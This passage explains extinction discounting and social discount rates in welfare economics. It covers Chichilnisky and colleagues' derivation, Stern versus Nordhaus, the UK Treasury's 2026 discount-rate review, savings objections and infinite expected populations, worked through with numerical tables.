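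s(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the probability of surviving t years is 0.999^t. This is about 0.90 for 100 years, 0.37 for 1,000 years and 0.00005 for 10,000 years.

Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that the hazard is always between 0 and 1, exclusive, and that s(t) approaches 0. The second assumption does not follow from the first. If h(t) is 1/(t + 1)², there is some risk at every date, but it shrinks so quickly that s(t) approaches 1/2, and humanity has an even chance of lasting forever.

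The hazard here includes only background risks, such as asteroids and the ageing sun. No policy under comparison can change these risks, so the survival probabilities are the same whatever society does.

### Sharing out the chances

For a fixed population of n people, permutation equity required the chooser to have the same chance, 1/n, of becoming each person. Let mᵢ be the chance of becoming person i when the population may be infinite. The new requirement is that mᵢ divided by the survival probability of i's generation must be the same constant k for everyone. If i belongs to generation t, this means

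mᵢ = k × s(t).

Generation t has n(t) members, so the chance of becoming one of them is k × s(t)n(t). The chances for all generations must add up to 1:

k × [s(1)n(1) + s(2)n(2) + s(3)n(3) + …] = 1.

The sum in square brackets is the expected population, N. If N is finite, k must be 1/N, and each person in generation t has a chance of s(t)/N. If N is infinite, the chances can't add up to 1, because they add up to infinity for any positive k and to 0 if k is 0. So chances of this kind exist if and only if the expected population is finite, and in that case there is only one way to assign them.

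Suppose a settlement can last at most three generations. The first is certain to exist, the second has an 80% chance and the third has a 40% chance.

| Generation | Survival probability | Size | Expected size | Chance of being a given member | Chance of being in the generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

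The expected population is 10, so k is 0.1. The chooser is less likely to become any given member of the third generation than any given member of the first. But the third generation is so much larger that the chooser is twice as likely to belong to it as to the first.

### Growth against extinction

Suppose the population grows at a constant rate g per period and the hazard is a constant h. Each term in the expected population is then (1 − h)(1 + g) times the one before, so the sum is finite only if

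(1 − h)(1 + g) < 1.

When this holds, N is the first term divided by 1 − (1 − h)(1 + g). The next table shows how sensitive N is to growth. It assumes that the first year is certain to happen and has 100 million births, and that the hazard is 0.1% a year.

| Permanent growth in births per year | Expected number of births |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 billion |
| 0.05% | about 200 billion |
| 0.09% | about 990 billion |
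| 0.10% | 100 trillion |
| 0.11% | infinite |

Only permanent growth matters for the condition. A few centuries of rapid growth followed by a steady population would make N larger but still finite. While such growth lasts, later generations can have more total weight than earlier ones. If births grow by 1% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the weight on each person falls by 0.1% a year, but the total weight on each year's births rises by about 0.9% a year.

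In the 2018 version, Chichilnisky and colleagues consider it plausible that world population will eventually stabilise. They claim that N is then finite as long as there is some probability of extinction at distant dates, however small. This is correct if the hazard stays above some positive level, but not necessarily if it keeps falling towards 0. For example, a hazard of 1/(t + 1) gives s(t) = 1/(t + 1), so extinction is eventually certain. But with one person in each generation, the expected population is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit.

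### From chances to an objective

A policy's value to the chooser is the sum, over all people, of the chance of becoming each person times that person's expected utility if their generation exists. This sum is infinite in length, so a finite N does not guarantee that it converges. Suppose each generation has one person, with utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and survival probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each person's utility times their survival probability is then 1, so the sum is infinite.

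Chichilnisky and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that utility is bounded, so there is a limit to how good or bad a life can be. Kenneth Arrow had already argued for this assumption on other grounds. If utility has no upper limit, we can construct gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes and infinite expected utility, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, and the date of extinction is itself a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes.

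If every utility lies between −B and B, each person's contribution to the sum has an absolute value of at most B times the chance of becoming them. Those chances add up to 1, so the absolute values of the contributions add up to at most B. The sum therefore has a finite value that doesn't depend on the order in which we count people, which was not guaranteed for the running totals in the last section.

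Let U(t) be the expected total utility of generation t if it exists. The objective is

W = [s(1)U(1) + s(2)U(2) + s(3)U(3) + …] / N.

The main theorem of the 2020 paper is that, when the size of each generation is fixed and utility is bounded, the equal-ratio requirement leads to this objective if and only if N is finite. Since N is the same for every policy, we can rank policies by the sum in square brackets. Each generation's total utility counts in proportion to its probability of existing under background risks, which is extinction discounting.

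In the settlement, suppose the two members of the first generation could each give up 0.10 in utility so that each of the ten members of the third would gain 0.06. The total loss is 0.20 and the expected total gain is 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24, so they should make the sacrifice.

The assumptions have different roles:

- The equal ratio makes a person's weight depend on their date of birth only through the probability that their generation will exist.
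- A finite expected population makes it possible for the chances to add up to 1.
- Bounded utility gives every policy a finite value that does not depend on the order of counting.
- Background risk keeps the survival probabilities and N the same for every policy. If a policy could change them, dividing by N might affect the ranking.
- Non-existence has a utility of 0, but this makes no difference while the sizes of generations are fixed. Subtracting a critical level c from everyone's utility would lower the sum by cN under every policy.

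Adding utilities follows from expected utility theory, as it did for a fixed population, not from the equal ratio. Asheim (2014) also adjusts equity between people for the probability that they exist, but bases each person's weight on how well off they are relative to others.

If there is one person in each generation and the hazard is constant, W equals Koopmans's discounted sum with α = 1 − h. In the last section's example, discounting with α = 0.9 ranked the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by about 0.053. Extinction discounting with a hazard of 10% gives the same result, because the people with good lives in the first stream are more likely to exist than those in the second. Someone with a pure time preference would rank the streams this way even if everyone were certain to live. But the weights in extinction discounting depend on facts about risk, and would change if we discovered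 that asteroids are less dangerous than we thought.

### How much the distant future counts

Before the 2020 paper, Chichilnisky had criticised discounted sums for creating a "dictatorship of the present". She meant that whenever a discounted sum ranks one policy above another, there is some date such that nothing that happens to people born after it could reverse the ranking. Extinction discounting has this property too. If births are steady and the hazard is 0.1% a year, people born more than 10,000 years from now together have less than 0.005% of the total weight.

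The reply in the 2018 version is that such a dictatorship "does not seem so unreasonable when future generations may not exist". This is a good reply if the survival probabilities are right. The distant future then has little weight because there will probably be nobody in it, and any people who do live then count as much as anyone else when we add up the utilities in that possible history.

Chichilnisky and colleagues nevertheless offer a mixed objective for those who want the far future to matter more. It puts weight 1 − w on a discounted sum and weight w on the utility levels that people keep returning to, or approach, in the infinitely distant future. They suggest reading w as the probability that extinction never happens. But finitely many people cannot affect the second part, just as they had no weight in the finitely additive lottery. If we took this reading literally, we would have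 to judge a history without extinction entirely by its distant future.

### Letting policies choose the size of generations

So far, each generation has had the same size under every policy. To let its size depend on the policy, Chichilnisky and colleagues use a fixed list of everyone who could be born under any of the policies, like the earlier pool of possible people. The list has q(t) names at date t, and anyone on it who is not born has a utility of 0.

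Since the list does not change, the previous argument applies to it. The chooser has a chance of s(t)/Q of becoming each possible person at date t, where

Q = s(1)q(1) + s(2)q(2) + s(3)q(3) + …

and Q must be finite. The n(t) people who are born contribute their total utility U(t), and the q(t) − n(t) people who are not born contribute nothing. The value of a policy is therefore

W = [s(1)U(1) + s(2)U(2) + s(3)U(3) + …] / Q.

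As with the earlier pool, the size of the list does not affect the ranking, so we can drop Q. This leaves total utilitarianism with extinction discounting.

This depends on dividing by Q, which is the same for every policy, rather than by the expected number of people under each policy. Suppose everyone in the first two generations of the settlement has a utility of 0.5. The third generation could have ten people at 0.5 or sixteen at 0.35.

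| | Ten people at 0.5 | Sixteen people at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total utility | 5.00 | 5.24 |
| Expected population | 10 | 12.4 |
| Value if we divide by Q = 12.4 | 0.403 | 0.423 |
| Value if we divide by each policy's own expected population | 0.500 | 0.423 |

Dividing by Q favours the larger generation, whereas dividing by each policy's own expected population favours the smaller one. The second approach is conditionalism, the view that a person's prospects should be judged as if they were certain to exist. The objective is therefore a total because of the fixed list and the value of non-existence, not because of extinction.

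As before, the choice of zero matters when the number of people can vary. With a critical level of 0.1, the two policies are equally good, and at any higher level the policy with the smaller generation is better.

In the 2018 version, Chichilnisky and colleagues give a life a utility of 0 if an impartial spectator would think it neither better nor worse that someone should come to live it. They propose this as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because a life that the spectator would find repugnant has a negative utility. But this ranks policies the same way as a critical level set at the spectator's zero, so it has the drawbacks of critical levels described earlier. The spectator still has to decide how good a life must be to be worth creating.

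Any two policies with finite expected populations can share a list, because we can take the larger of the two generations at each date, and the result cannot have a higher expected population than the sum of the two policies' expected populations. But an infinite set of policies may have no suitable list. Suppose the survival probability s(t) halves with each generation, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. For every date T, there is a policy that puts 2ᵀ people in generation T and one person in each of the others. Each of these policies has an expected population of at most 2, but a list for all of them needs 2ᵗ names at every date t. Each date then adds 1 to Q, so Q is infinite. We can still calculate and compare the expected total utility of these policies, but we cannot describe the comparison of all of them as a single choice in the original position.

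### Drawing a person before or after extinction

A chooser who wants to be impartial could instead wait until humanity has died out and then have an equal chance of being each person who actually lived. If extinction is certain to happen eventually, only finitely many people will have lived by then, so this lottery exists even if the expected population is infinite.

Suppose there is one person in each of two generations. The first person has a utility of 4 and is certain to exist. The second has a one-half chance of existing and will have a utility of 10 if they do. There are two possible histories, a shorter one with only the first generation and a longer one with both. The chooser could therefore turn out to be the first person in the shorter history, the first person in the longer history, or the second person in the longer history.

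| | First person, shorter history | First person, longer history | Second person, longer history | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4 | 4 | 10 | |
| Weighting by survival | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Drawing after extinction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.5 |

Chichilnisky and colleagues weight by survival. The survival probabilities, 1 and 1/2, sum to N = 1.5, so the chooser has a 2/3 chance of being the first person and a 1/3 chance of being the second. The value is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6. Drawing after extinction gives 4 in the shorter history and an average of 7 in the longer one. Each history has probability 1/2, so the value is 5.5.

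The weights differ because the methods treat histories with different numbers of people differently. Drawing after extinction gives each history a weight equal to its probability, which the people who live in that history share. The first person has all of that weight in the shorter history but only half in the longer one. Weighting by survival gives each person the full probability of every history they live in, then divides these weights by N. This gives expected total utility divided by expected population, or 9/1.5, whereas drawing after extinction gives expected average utility.

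The difference can affect decisions. Suppose the first person could give up 1 unit of utility to make the second person better off by x, if the second person exists. Weighting by survival recommends this if x is more than 2, because the second person has a one-half chance of existing. Drawing after extinction recommends it only if x is more than 3, because the first person's weight is 3/4 and the second person's is 1/4. If the second generation had nine people, each of them would have a weight of 0.05 and the first person would have 0.55. A gain for one of the nine would then have to be more than 11 times the first person's loss. Drawing after extinction therefore discounts later people twice, once because they might not exist and again because the histories in which they exist contain more people.

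### Which method is impartial

Both methods are impartial in some sense. Drawing after extinction gives everyone who actually lives the same chance. Weighting by survival gives equal importance to benefits of the same size and probability, regardless of who receives them or how many other people exist.

Drawing after extinction can lower the value when one person's expected utility rises and nobody else is affected. Suppose the first person could have a utility of 2 in the shorter history and 7 in the longer one, instead of 4 in both. Their expected utility would rise from 4 to 4.5, and the second person would be unaffected. Weighting by survival raises the value from 6 to about 6.33, but drawing after extinction lowers it from 5.5 to 5.25. The earlier example of Ana and Ben showed the same problem with averages.

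Weighting by survival has a different problem. In the table, it gives the chooser a two-thirds chance of ending up in the longer history, although that history's actual probability is one half. We could try to keep the actual probability and change the chances within the longer history, so that the chooser becomes the second person with probability 2/3 if that person exists. This fits Chichilnisky and colleagues' description of mᵢ/s(t) as the probability of becoming person i given that i's generation exists.

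But this reading does not always work. If the third generation of the settlement had twenty people instead of ten, N would be 14 and the ratio would be 1/14 for everyone. The chance of being in the third generation, given that it exists, would then be 20/14, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. The weights are still well defined and add up to 1.

When the list of possible people is finite, another method keeps the actual probability of extinction. The chooser has an equal chance of being either person and may never exist. They have a 1/2 chance of a life at 4, a 1/4 chance of a life at 10 and a 1/4 chance of no life. If non-existence is worth 0, this prospect is worth 4.5. Dividing by the 3/4 chance of existing gives 6 again, so the weights in the first method are the chances of being each person, given that the chooser exists. If the list is infinite, the chooser can't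 have an equal chance of being each possible person, but the final weights still make sense as long as N is finite.

Weighting by survival treats people born earlier and later equally, in the sense of permutation equity, when each person's situation includes the chance of never living. If the two people swapped lives but kept their chances of living, so that the first had 10 and the second had 4, expected total utility would rise from 9 to 12. If they also swapped those chances, so that the second was certain to live and the first had a one-half chance, the total would still be 9. The background risk makes this full swap impossible in practice. It also keeps the expected utilities of people in the distant future close to 0, which excludes the streams used to prove that equal treatment conflicts with continuity.

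Someone who doubts that people can have a chance of never existing may not accept this defence, but they can reach the same ranking by looking at the histories one at a time. Total utility is 4 in the shorter history and 14 in the longer one, counting each person who lives once. Multiplying each total by its probability of one half and adding the results gives 9. Described this way, extinction discounting gives everyone's utility equal importance, though it assumes that we should add utilities and not average them.

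### Whether the rankings last

A plan is consistent over time if people who follow it have no reason to abandon it later, unless they learn something the plan did not allow for. Weighting by survival produces plans that are consistent in this sense. If humanity survives to date T, the probability that it will survive to a later date t rises from s(t) to s(t)/s(T). All the weights on future generations rise by the same factor, so any two plans that differ only after date T are still ranked the same way. People who have died can be left out because their utilities add the same amount to both plans.

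Drawing after extinction is consistent only if everyone who has ever lived remains in the average. Chichilnisky and colleagues use earlier work by Hammond to make this point about average utilitarianism in general. We would have to keep counting everyone who was alive when the planning began, even thousands of years after their deaths.

Suppose the first generation has eight people and the second has one, and both are certain to exist. A third generation of one person has a one-half chance of existing. The second generation could give up 1 unit of utility to benefit the third by 2.5 units.

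| | Cost to second generation | Expected benefit to third generation | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by survival, at any time | 1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Drawing after extinction, everyone counted | 0.106 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Drawing after extinction, first generation left out | 0.75 | 0.625 | No |

If the average includes everyone, it covers nine people when the third generation does not exist and ten when it does. The second generation therefore has a weight of ½ × 1/9 + ½ × 1/10, or about 0.106, and the third has a weight of 0.05. If the second generation leaves the eight earlier people out of the average, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The second generation would then abandon the plan that everybody accepted at the start when the time came to carry it out.

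Keeping the dead in the average prevents this, but it makes the right decision depend on how many people have died. If there had been no first generation, the sacrifice would have been wrong from the start. Parfit raised a similar objection to average utilitarianism, that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. With survival weighting, the second generation needs to know only what it would give up, what the third would gain and how likely the third is to exist.

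## Discount rates for long-lived policies

Extinction discounting gives less weight to the utility of people who may never exist, but governments usually appraise policies by adding up costs and benefits in money. To compare a pound spent on a flood barrier today with a pound of damage it prevents in a century, they need a discount rate for consumption. That rate depends on how likely people are to be around to benefit and how rich they will be.

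### From utility to pounds

The marginal utility of consumption is the extra utility someone gets from one more pound. It usually falls as people get richer, and its elasticity, e, is the percentage by which it falls when consumption rises by 1%. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if e is 1, and a quarter as much if e is 2. In the earlier example where utility was the square root of income, e was 1/2.

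Suppose consumption per person grows at a steady rate g. After t years it has risen by a factor of exp(gt), where exp is the exponential function, so marginal utility has fallen by a factor of exp(−egt). If the weight on utility also falls at a rate p, a pound in year t is worth

exp(−pt) × exp(−egt) = exp(−(p + eg)t)

pounds today. This is the discount factor, and the discount rate for consumption is therefore

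r = p + eg.

Economists often call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving, but Chichilnisky and colleagues note that the paper's closest equation contains a different elasticity.

Under the equal-chance objective with extinction discounting, p is just the hazard rate, and e depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. A chooser who is indifferent between £20,000 for certain and an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 has an e of 1. One who would accept as little as £16,000 for certain in place of the same gamble has an e of 2.

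The growth term can also be negative. If unmanaged climate change made people 0.5% poorer every year, then with p at 0.1% and e at 2, r would be −0.9%, and a pound in 100 years would be worth about £2.50 today. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore consider it a serious mistake to talk about "the discount rate" as if there were only one. The right rate depends on who gets the money and what has happened to the world by then, which the policy partly determines.

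### Richer, less likely to exist, or merely later

Suppose a policy would give someone £100 of extra consumption 100 years from now. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, an e of 1 and consumption growth of 1.3% a year, discounting makes that consumption worth about £25 today, mainly because the recipient will be richer.

If the policy instead spares that person a painful illness, their wealth may not affect how bad the illness would be. If so, discounting utility for risk means that preventing the illness counts for about 90% as much as preventing the same illness today, because there is roughly a 10% chance that humanity will have died out by then.

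Someone who adds a pure time preference of 1.4% a year would give the future illness only 22% of the weight of the present one, although it is just as painful and no less likely. In an example from Chichilnisky and colleagues, a pure time preference of 2% makes a life that starts in 35 years count half as much as an identical life that starts now. They find it hard to think of a serious ethical argument for this. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", although he adopted it later in the same paper.

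People are often impatient about their own lives, but someone who spends too much at 30 and is poor at 70 has mainly harmed themselves. The consequences of a policy that favours the present fall on other people. Market interest rates are a limited guide to ethics for a similar reason, since they reflect the choices of impatient people in imperfect capital markets, and people who are not yet born cannot take part.

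### The Stern Review and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern was also one of the three economists who later derived extinction discounting from the original position. His main critic was William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change. The first and last rows of the table give Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters from that period, and the other rows change one parameter at a time.

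| | p | e | g | r | Value today of £100 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £25 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's p | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | £6.10 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's e | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | £6.70 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's g | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% | £12.20 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's p | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% | £1.70 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | £0.40 |

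A benefit a century away keeps about 25% of its value at Stern's rate and 0.4% at Nordhaus's, a ratio of about 60 to 1. The two rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. The difference in p accounts for 1.4 points, or about a third, and the difference in the product eg accounts for 2.7. Because e and g are multiplied together, their shares of the 2.7 depend on which we change first. Averaging over the two orders gives about 1.65 points for e and 1.05 for g.

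If Nordhaus had accepted Stern's p and changed nothing else, £100 in a century would still have been worth less than £2 today. Their disagreement was therefore only partly about whether future people's welfare should count equally.

Stern based p on an ethical argument, whereas Nordhaus chose p and e together so that his model would reproduce the returns people earn on capital. But market returns alone cannot determine p. When growth is 2%, a return of 5.5% is consistent with a p of 1.5% and an e of 2, and also with a p of 0.1% and an e of 2.7.

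In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus put Stern's values of p and e into his own model, which raised the best initial carbon price roughly tenfold. When he kept p at 0.1% but raised e to 3, to bring returns back towards market levels, the price fell almost to its original level.

### How large the hazard is

The Stern Review chose its extinction rate of 0.1% a year by calculating humanity's chance of survival at several hazard rates and judging which was reasonable, rather than by adding up the chances of particular disasters. It remarked that even 0.1% a year, which gives a 10% chance of extinction within a century, seemed high. At 1.5% a year, Nordhaus's p, the chance of surviving the century would be 22%. Someone who uses that p but thinks extinction is much less likely than this must have some pure time preference.

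An error in a small hazard has little effect on r. Cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers Stern's discount rate from 1.4% to 1.31% and raises the present value of £100 received in a century from £25 to £27. It has a much larger effect on the weight given to utility in the distant future, which after 1,000 years is about 37% with the higher hazard and 90% with the lower one. Uncertainty about the hazard can also make the effective rate fall over time.

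Experts disagree about the rate of pure time preference. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje reported the parameters recommended by about 200 experts on social discounting. The most common rate of pure time preference was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority who recommended high rates pulled the mean up to 1.1%. The survey is good evidence of how much experts disagree, though we cannot use it to determine which of them is right about a moral question.

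### What the British government uses

The Green Book is the British government's manual for appraising public policies and projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), which supplements it, divides a standard discount rate of 3.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% for growth, with an elasticity of marginal utility (e) of 1.0.

HM Treasury describes the 1.0% as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from unrelated natural disasters. The figure also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to be larger when the country is richer. It is therefore not an official estimate of the risk of extinction. If it were, the hazard rate would be ten times as high as Stern's, and humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century.

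The February guidance also illustrates the difference between discounting consumption and discounting utility. HM Treasury discounted effects on health and life at 1.5%, leaving out the growth term because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. For projects lasting more than 50 years, it asked officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. It said it based this test on the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference cannot justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

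The Treasury had already commissioned an independent review of these rates. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended lowering the standard rate to 3%. They thought the growth forecast was out of date and e was too low. They kept pure time preference at 0.5%, relying partly on expert opinion, but acknowledged that few good estimates exist of what society prefers and that some accounts of welfare require it to be zero.

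| | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| e × g | 1.0 × 2.0% = 2.0% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with other evidence | None | +0.125% |
| Risk term | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3.0% |

The risk term is 1.0% in both columns but has a different meaning in each. Freeman and Groom objected that the old term combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, without specifying how much of each. They reinterpreted the 1.0% as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

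They also treated the possibility of a disaster that leaves survivors very poor as lowering the discount rate, because an extra pound would be worth a lot to those survivors. The possibility of extinction raises the rate, because the pound would be worth nothing if no one survived. Freeman and Groom proposed a rate of only 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics.

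Both schedules fall over time. Suppose p is 0.1% and e is 1, and consumption is equally likely to grow at 2% forever or not at all. The discount rate is then either 2.1% or 0.1%. A pound received in 100 years is worth £0.12 today in the first case and £0.90 in the second, or about £0.51 on average. That is equivalent to a single rate of 0.67%, below the 1.1% average of the two rates. The no-growth case has a growing influence on the average over time because future pounds are discounted less in that case.

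Freeman and Groom used this kind of uncertainty to justify rates of 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. £100 in a century is worth about £5 today under the February schedule and about £8 under theirs, which raises the value to £34 if the money comes from a project that protects against disasters. Beyond 125 years, they recommended analysing effects on welfare directly, because small errors in a discount rate become very large errors in value. They also wanted to drop the test that excludes pure time preference and instead show officials the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period.

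In September 2026, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would adopt the 3% rate, and the government confirmed the change in that autumn's Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The 3% rate alone does not show how much the government now allows for catastrophic risk, because the same total could be divided in different ways.

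### Whether a low rate demands too much saving

If future welfare counts almost as much as present welfare, people today may have to give up a great deal. Arrow, drawing on Koopmans, imagined an economy where goods cannot be stored and only the first generation can invest, and only once. Each unit it gives up produces a small extra amount for every later generation, forever. If utility is not discounted, a finite sacrifice brings an infinite gain, so the first generation should give up nearly everything it has.

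A risk of extinction makes the gain finite, but the gain can still be large. If each unit the first generation gives up produces 0.02 units per period, and the risk of extinction is 0.1% per period, later people can expect to receive about 20 units in total for each unit given up.

Arrow considered it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but he had a very strong intuition that no generation can be morally required to save so much. He concluded that this intuition should override the principle of equal treatment. In 2007 he added that a p of zero implies much higher savings rates than we observe. Observed rates are weaker evidence than the intuition, because they partly reflect people's impatience and may not match how much people ought to save.

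Partha Dasgupta made a similar objection to the Stern Review in 2007. Suppose capital always earns 4% a year and the economy grows only because people save. Saving more is worthwhile as long as the return is higher than r, so under the best plan r = p + eg = 4%, and growth is (4% − p)/e. Growth also equals the savings rate times 4%, so the best savings rate is (4% − p)/(4% × e).

| e | Savings rate if p = 0.1% | Savings rate if p = 1.5% |
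|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 20.8% |

With Stern's p and e, people should save 97.5% of their income. Raising p to 1.5% still leaves the saving rate at 62.5%, whereas raising e to 2 instead would halve the original rate. The reason for favouring the present is also better with a higher e, because the first generation sacrifices less on account of being poorer than its descendants, not because it comes first. If climate change made later people poorer, the same e would require more sacrifice on their behalf, while pure time preference would still favour the present.

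However, defenders of the equal-chance objective cannot raise e just to make the savings rate seem acceptable, because e has to match the risks that the chooser would take in the original position. If the chooser's e is 1, defenders cannot appeal to a higher value.

The 97.5% figure also depends on the assumption that returns to capital never diminish. In a standard growth model with diminishing returns, if technical progress raises consumption by 1.3% a year and capital earns a third of all income, the best long-run savings rate, after replacing worn-out capital, is one third of g/r. With Stern's parameters, this is about 31%, and raising e to 2 lowers it to 16%. These rates may be demanding, but they are not absurd. Chichilnisky and colleagues also point out that Ramsey found a best savings plan without discounting utility. With a steady population, such a plan can exist if r is higher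 than the rate of technical progress, which is true even when p is zero, as long as e is greater than 1.

Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz gave a more general reply in 2003. They proved that for any efficient plan under which consumption never falls, there is a utility function for which only that plan maximises the undiscounted sum of utilities. Equal weights therefore require excessive saving only under some utility functions. But in the equal-chance objective, the chooser's preferences already determine the utility function, so we cannot select one to justify the plan we want.

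Their proof also assumes that every such plan maximises the total value of consumption at some set of discount factors that decline over time and add up to a finite total. Chichilnisky and colleagues think this assumption may exclude the kind of climate emergency that the world now faces, where an extra unit of consumption could be worth more in the future than today.

Arrow accepted the savings objection but still thought the argument for limiting climate change held. Using the Stern Review's estimates, he supposed that climate policy would permanently cost 1% of output, and that growth would be 1.3% a year with the policy and 1.2% without it. With e at 2, the policy was worth its cost for any p below about 8.5%. He concluded that the case for stabilising carbon dioxide at around 550 parts per million hardly depended on the argument about p.

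That conclusion depends on the Review's estimates of the damage, and it concerns whether to act at all. The tenfold change in Nordhaus's carbon price suggests that p and e can still greatly affect how much to do and how soon. Chichilnisky and colleagues consider Arrow's target far too high given later evidence about the damage. But they argue that the savings objection has weakened since he wrote, because rapid progress in renewable energy and other low-carbon technologies has reduced the sacrifice that climate policy requires.

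## Infinite expected populations and small chances of enormous ones

The chances in the extinction-adjusted original position add up to 1 only if the expected population is finite. The expected population can be infinite even though humanity will probably die out. This happens if the population keeps growing faster than its chance of survival falls, if humanity has any chance of lasting forever, or if we have certain kinds of uncertainty about the hazard.

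### Endless growth and endless survival

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, permanent growth in births of 0.11% a year is enough to make the expected population infinite. But growth at a constant percentage rate cannot go on forever if there is a limit to how densely people can live. Even a population that spread through space at the speed of light could then grow only in proportion to the cube of time. If one person were born in year 1, eight in year 2, 27 in year 3 and so on, the expected total number of births under a constant 0.1% hazard would be about 6 trillion.

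A chance of lasting forever is harder to rule out. If the chance is one in a billion, the survival probability never falls below one in a billion, so every generation of a billion people adds at least one person to the expected population, and the sum is infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues exclude this by assuming that survival probabilities approach zero. Ord points out that avoiding the problem requires absolute certainty that the future is finite. He mentions a 1979 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson for having infinitely many years of conscious experience on a finite supply of energy, by hibernating for longer and longer periods. The scheme may well be impossible, but the expected population is infinite unless the probability that it works is exactly zero.

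### An unknown hazard

Now suppose extinction is certain to happen eventually and the hazard is constant, but we don't know what it is. If it were h, the chance of surviving to year t would be exp(−ht). If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and H, the chance of survival is the average of exp(−ht) over that range:

s(t) = [1 − exp(−Ht)] / (Ht)

After a long time, exp(−Ht) is close to zero, so s(t) is close to 1/(Ht). The table compares a known hazard of 0.1% a year with an uncertain hazard that has the same average but could be anything from 0 to 0.2% a year.

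| Years from now | Survival probability, known hazard | Survival probability, unknown hazard | Effective discount rate per year, unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.097% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.069% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.010% |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 | 0.001% |

With the known hazard, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years. With the unknown hazard, the years between 1,000 and 10,000 add roughly 1,000 years to the expected duration, and every later tenfold extension of the horizon adds about 1,150 more, so the expected duration grows without limit. There is a 10% chance that the hazard is less than a tenth of H, a 1% chance that it is less than a hundredth of H, and so on. The hazard is ten times less likely to be in each smaller range, but humanity would last about ten times longer if it were.

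The effective discount rate is the rate at which s(t) falls. It starts at the average hazard of 0.1% and later approaches 1/t. It declines because humanity is more likely to survive for a long time if the hazard is low, so the histories in which anyone is alive in 10,000 years mostly have a very low hazard. Uncertain economic growth makes the discount rate for consumption fall in a similar way.

A falling discount rate need not lead people to abandon their plans. If humanity survives for 10,000 years, people will have learned that the hazard is probably low, and they will then discount at about 0.01% a year, as the original plan assumed.

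The infinite result depends on what we believe about extremely small hazards. If we were certain that the hazard was at least one in a billion a year, the expected duration would be about 7,250 years. If we thought very low hazards less likely than higher ones, with a probability density proportional to h, the expected duration would be 1,000 years. Nothing we could observe in a few centuries would rule out either of these sets of beliefs or the one that gives the infinite result.

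Even if the expected population is infinite, extinction discounting can compare two policies that affect people only for a limited time, because the difference between their sums is finite. But a permanent gain of a millionth of a unit for every later person would outweigh any loss to people alive today. This is Arrow's objection about excessive saving, except that the risk of extinction no longer limits the gain.

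### Dictatorships of the present and the future

Even when the expected population is finite, extinction discounting is what Chichilnisky called a dictatorship of the present: for each comparison, there is a date after which no changes to people's utilities could reverse the ranking. Suppose each generation has one person, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1 and fall by 0.1% a year. If one policy is ahead by 0.05, changes after about 3,700 years can't reverse the ranking, because people born later have less than 2.5% of the total weight.

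A dictatorship of the future ignores the near term in the same way. Whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date before which no changes could reverse the order. An example is a rule that ranks streams by the level utility approaches in the long run. Under this rule, a trillion generations of misery do not matter if things go well afterwards.

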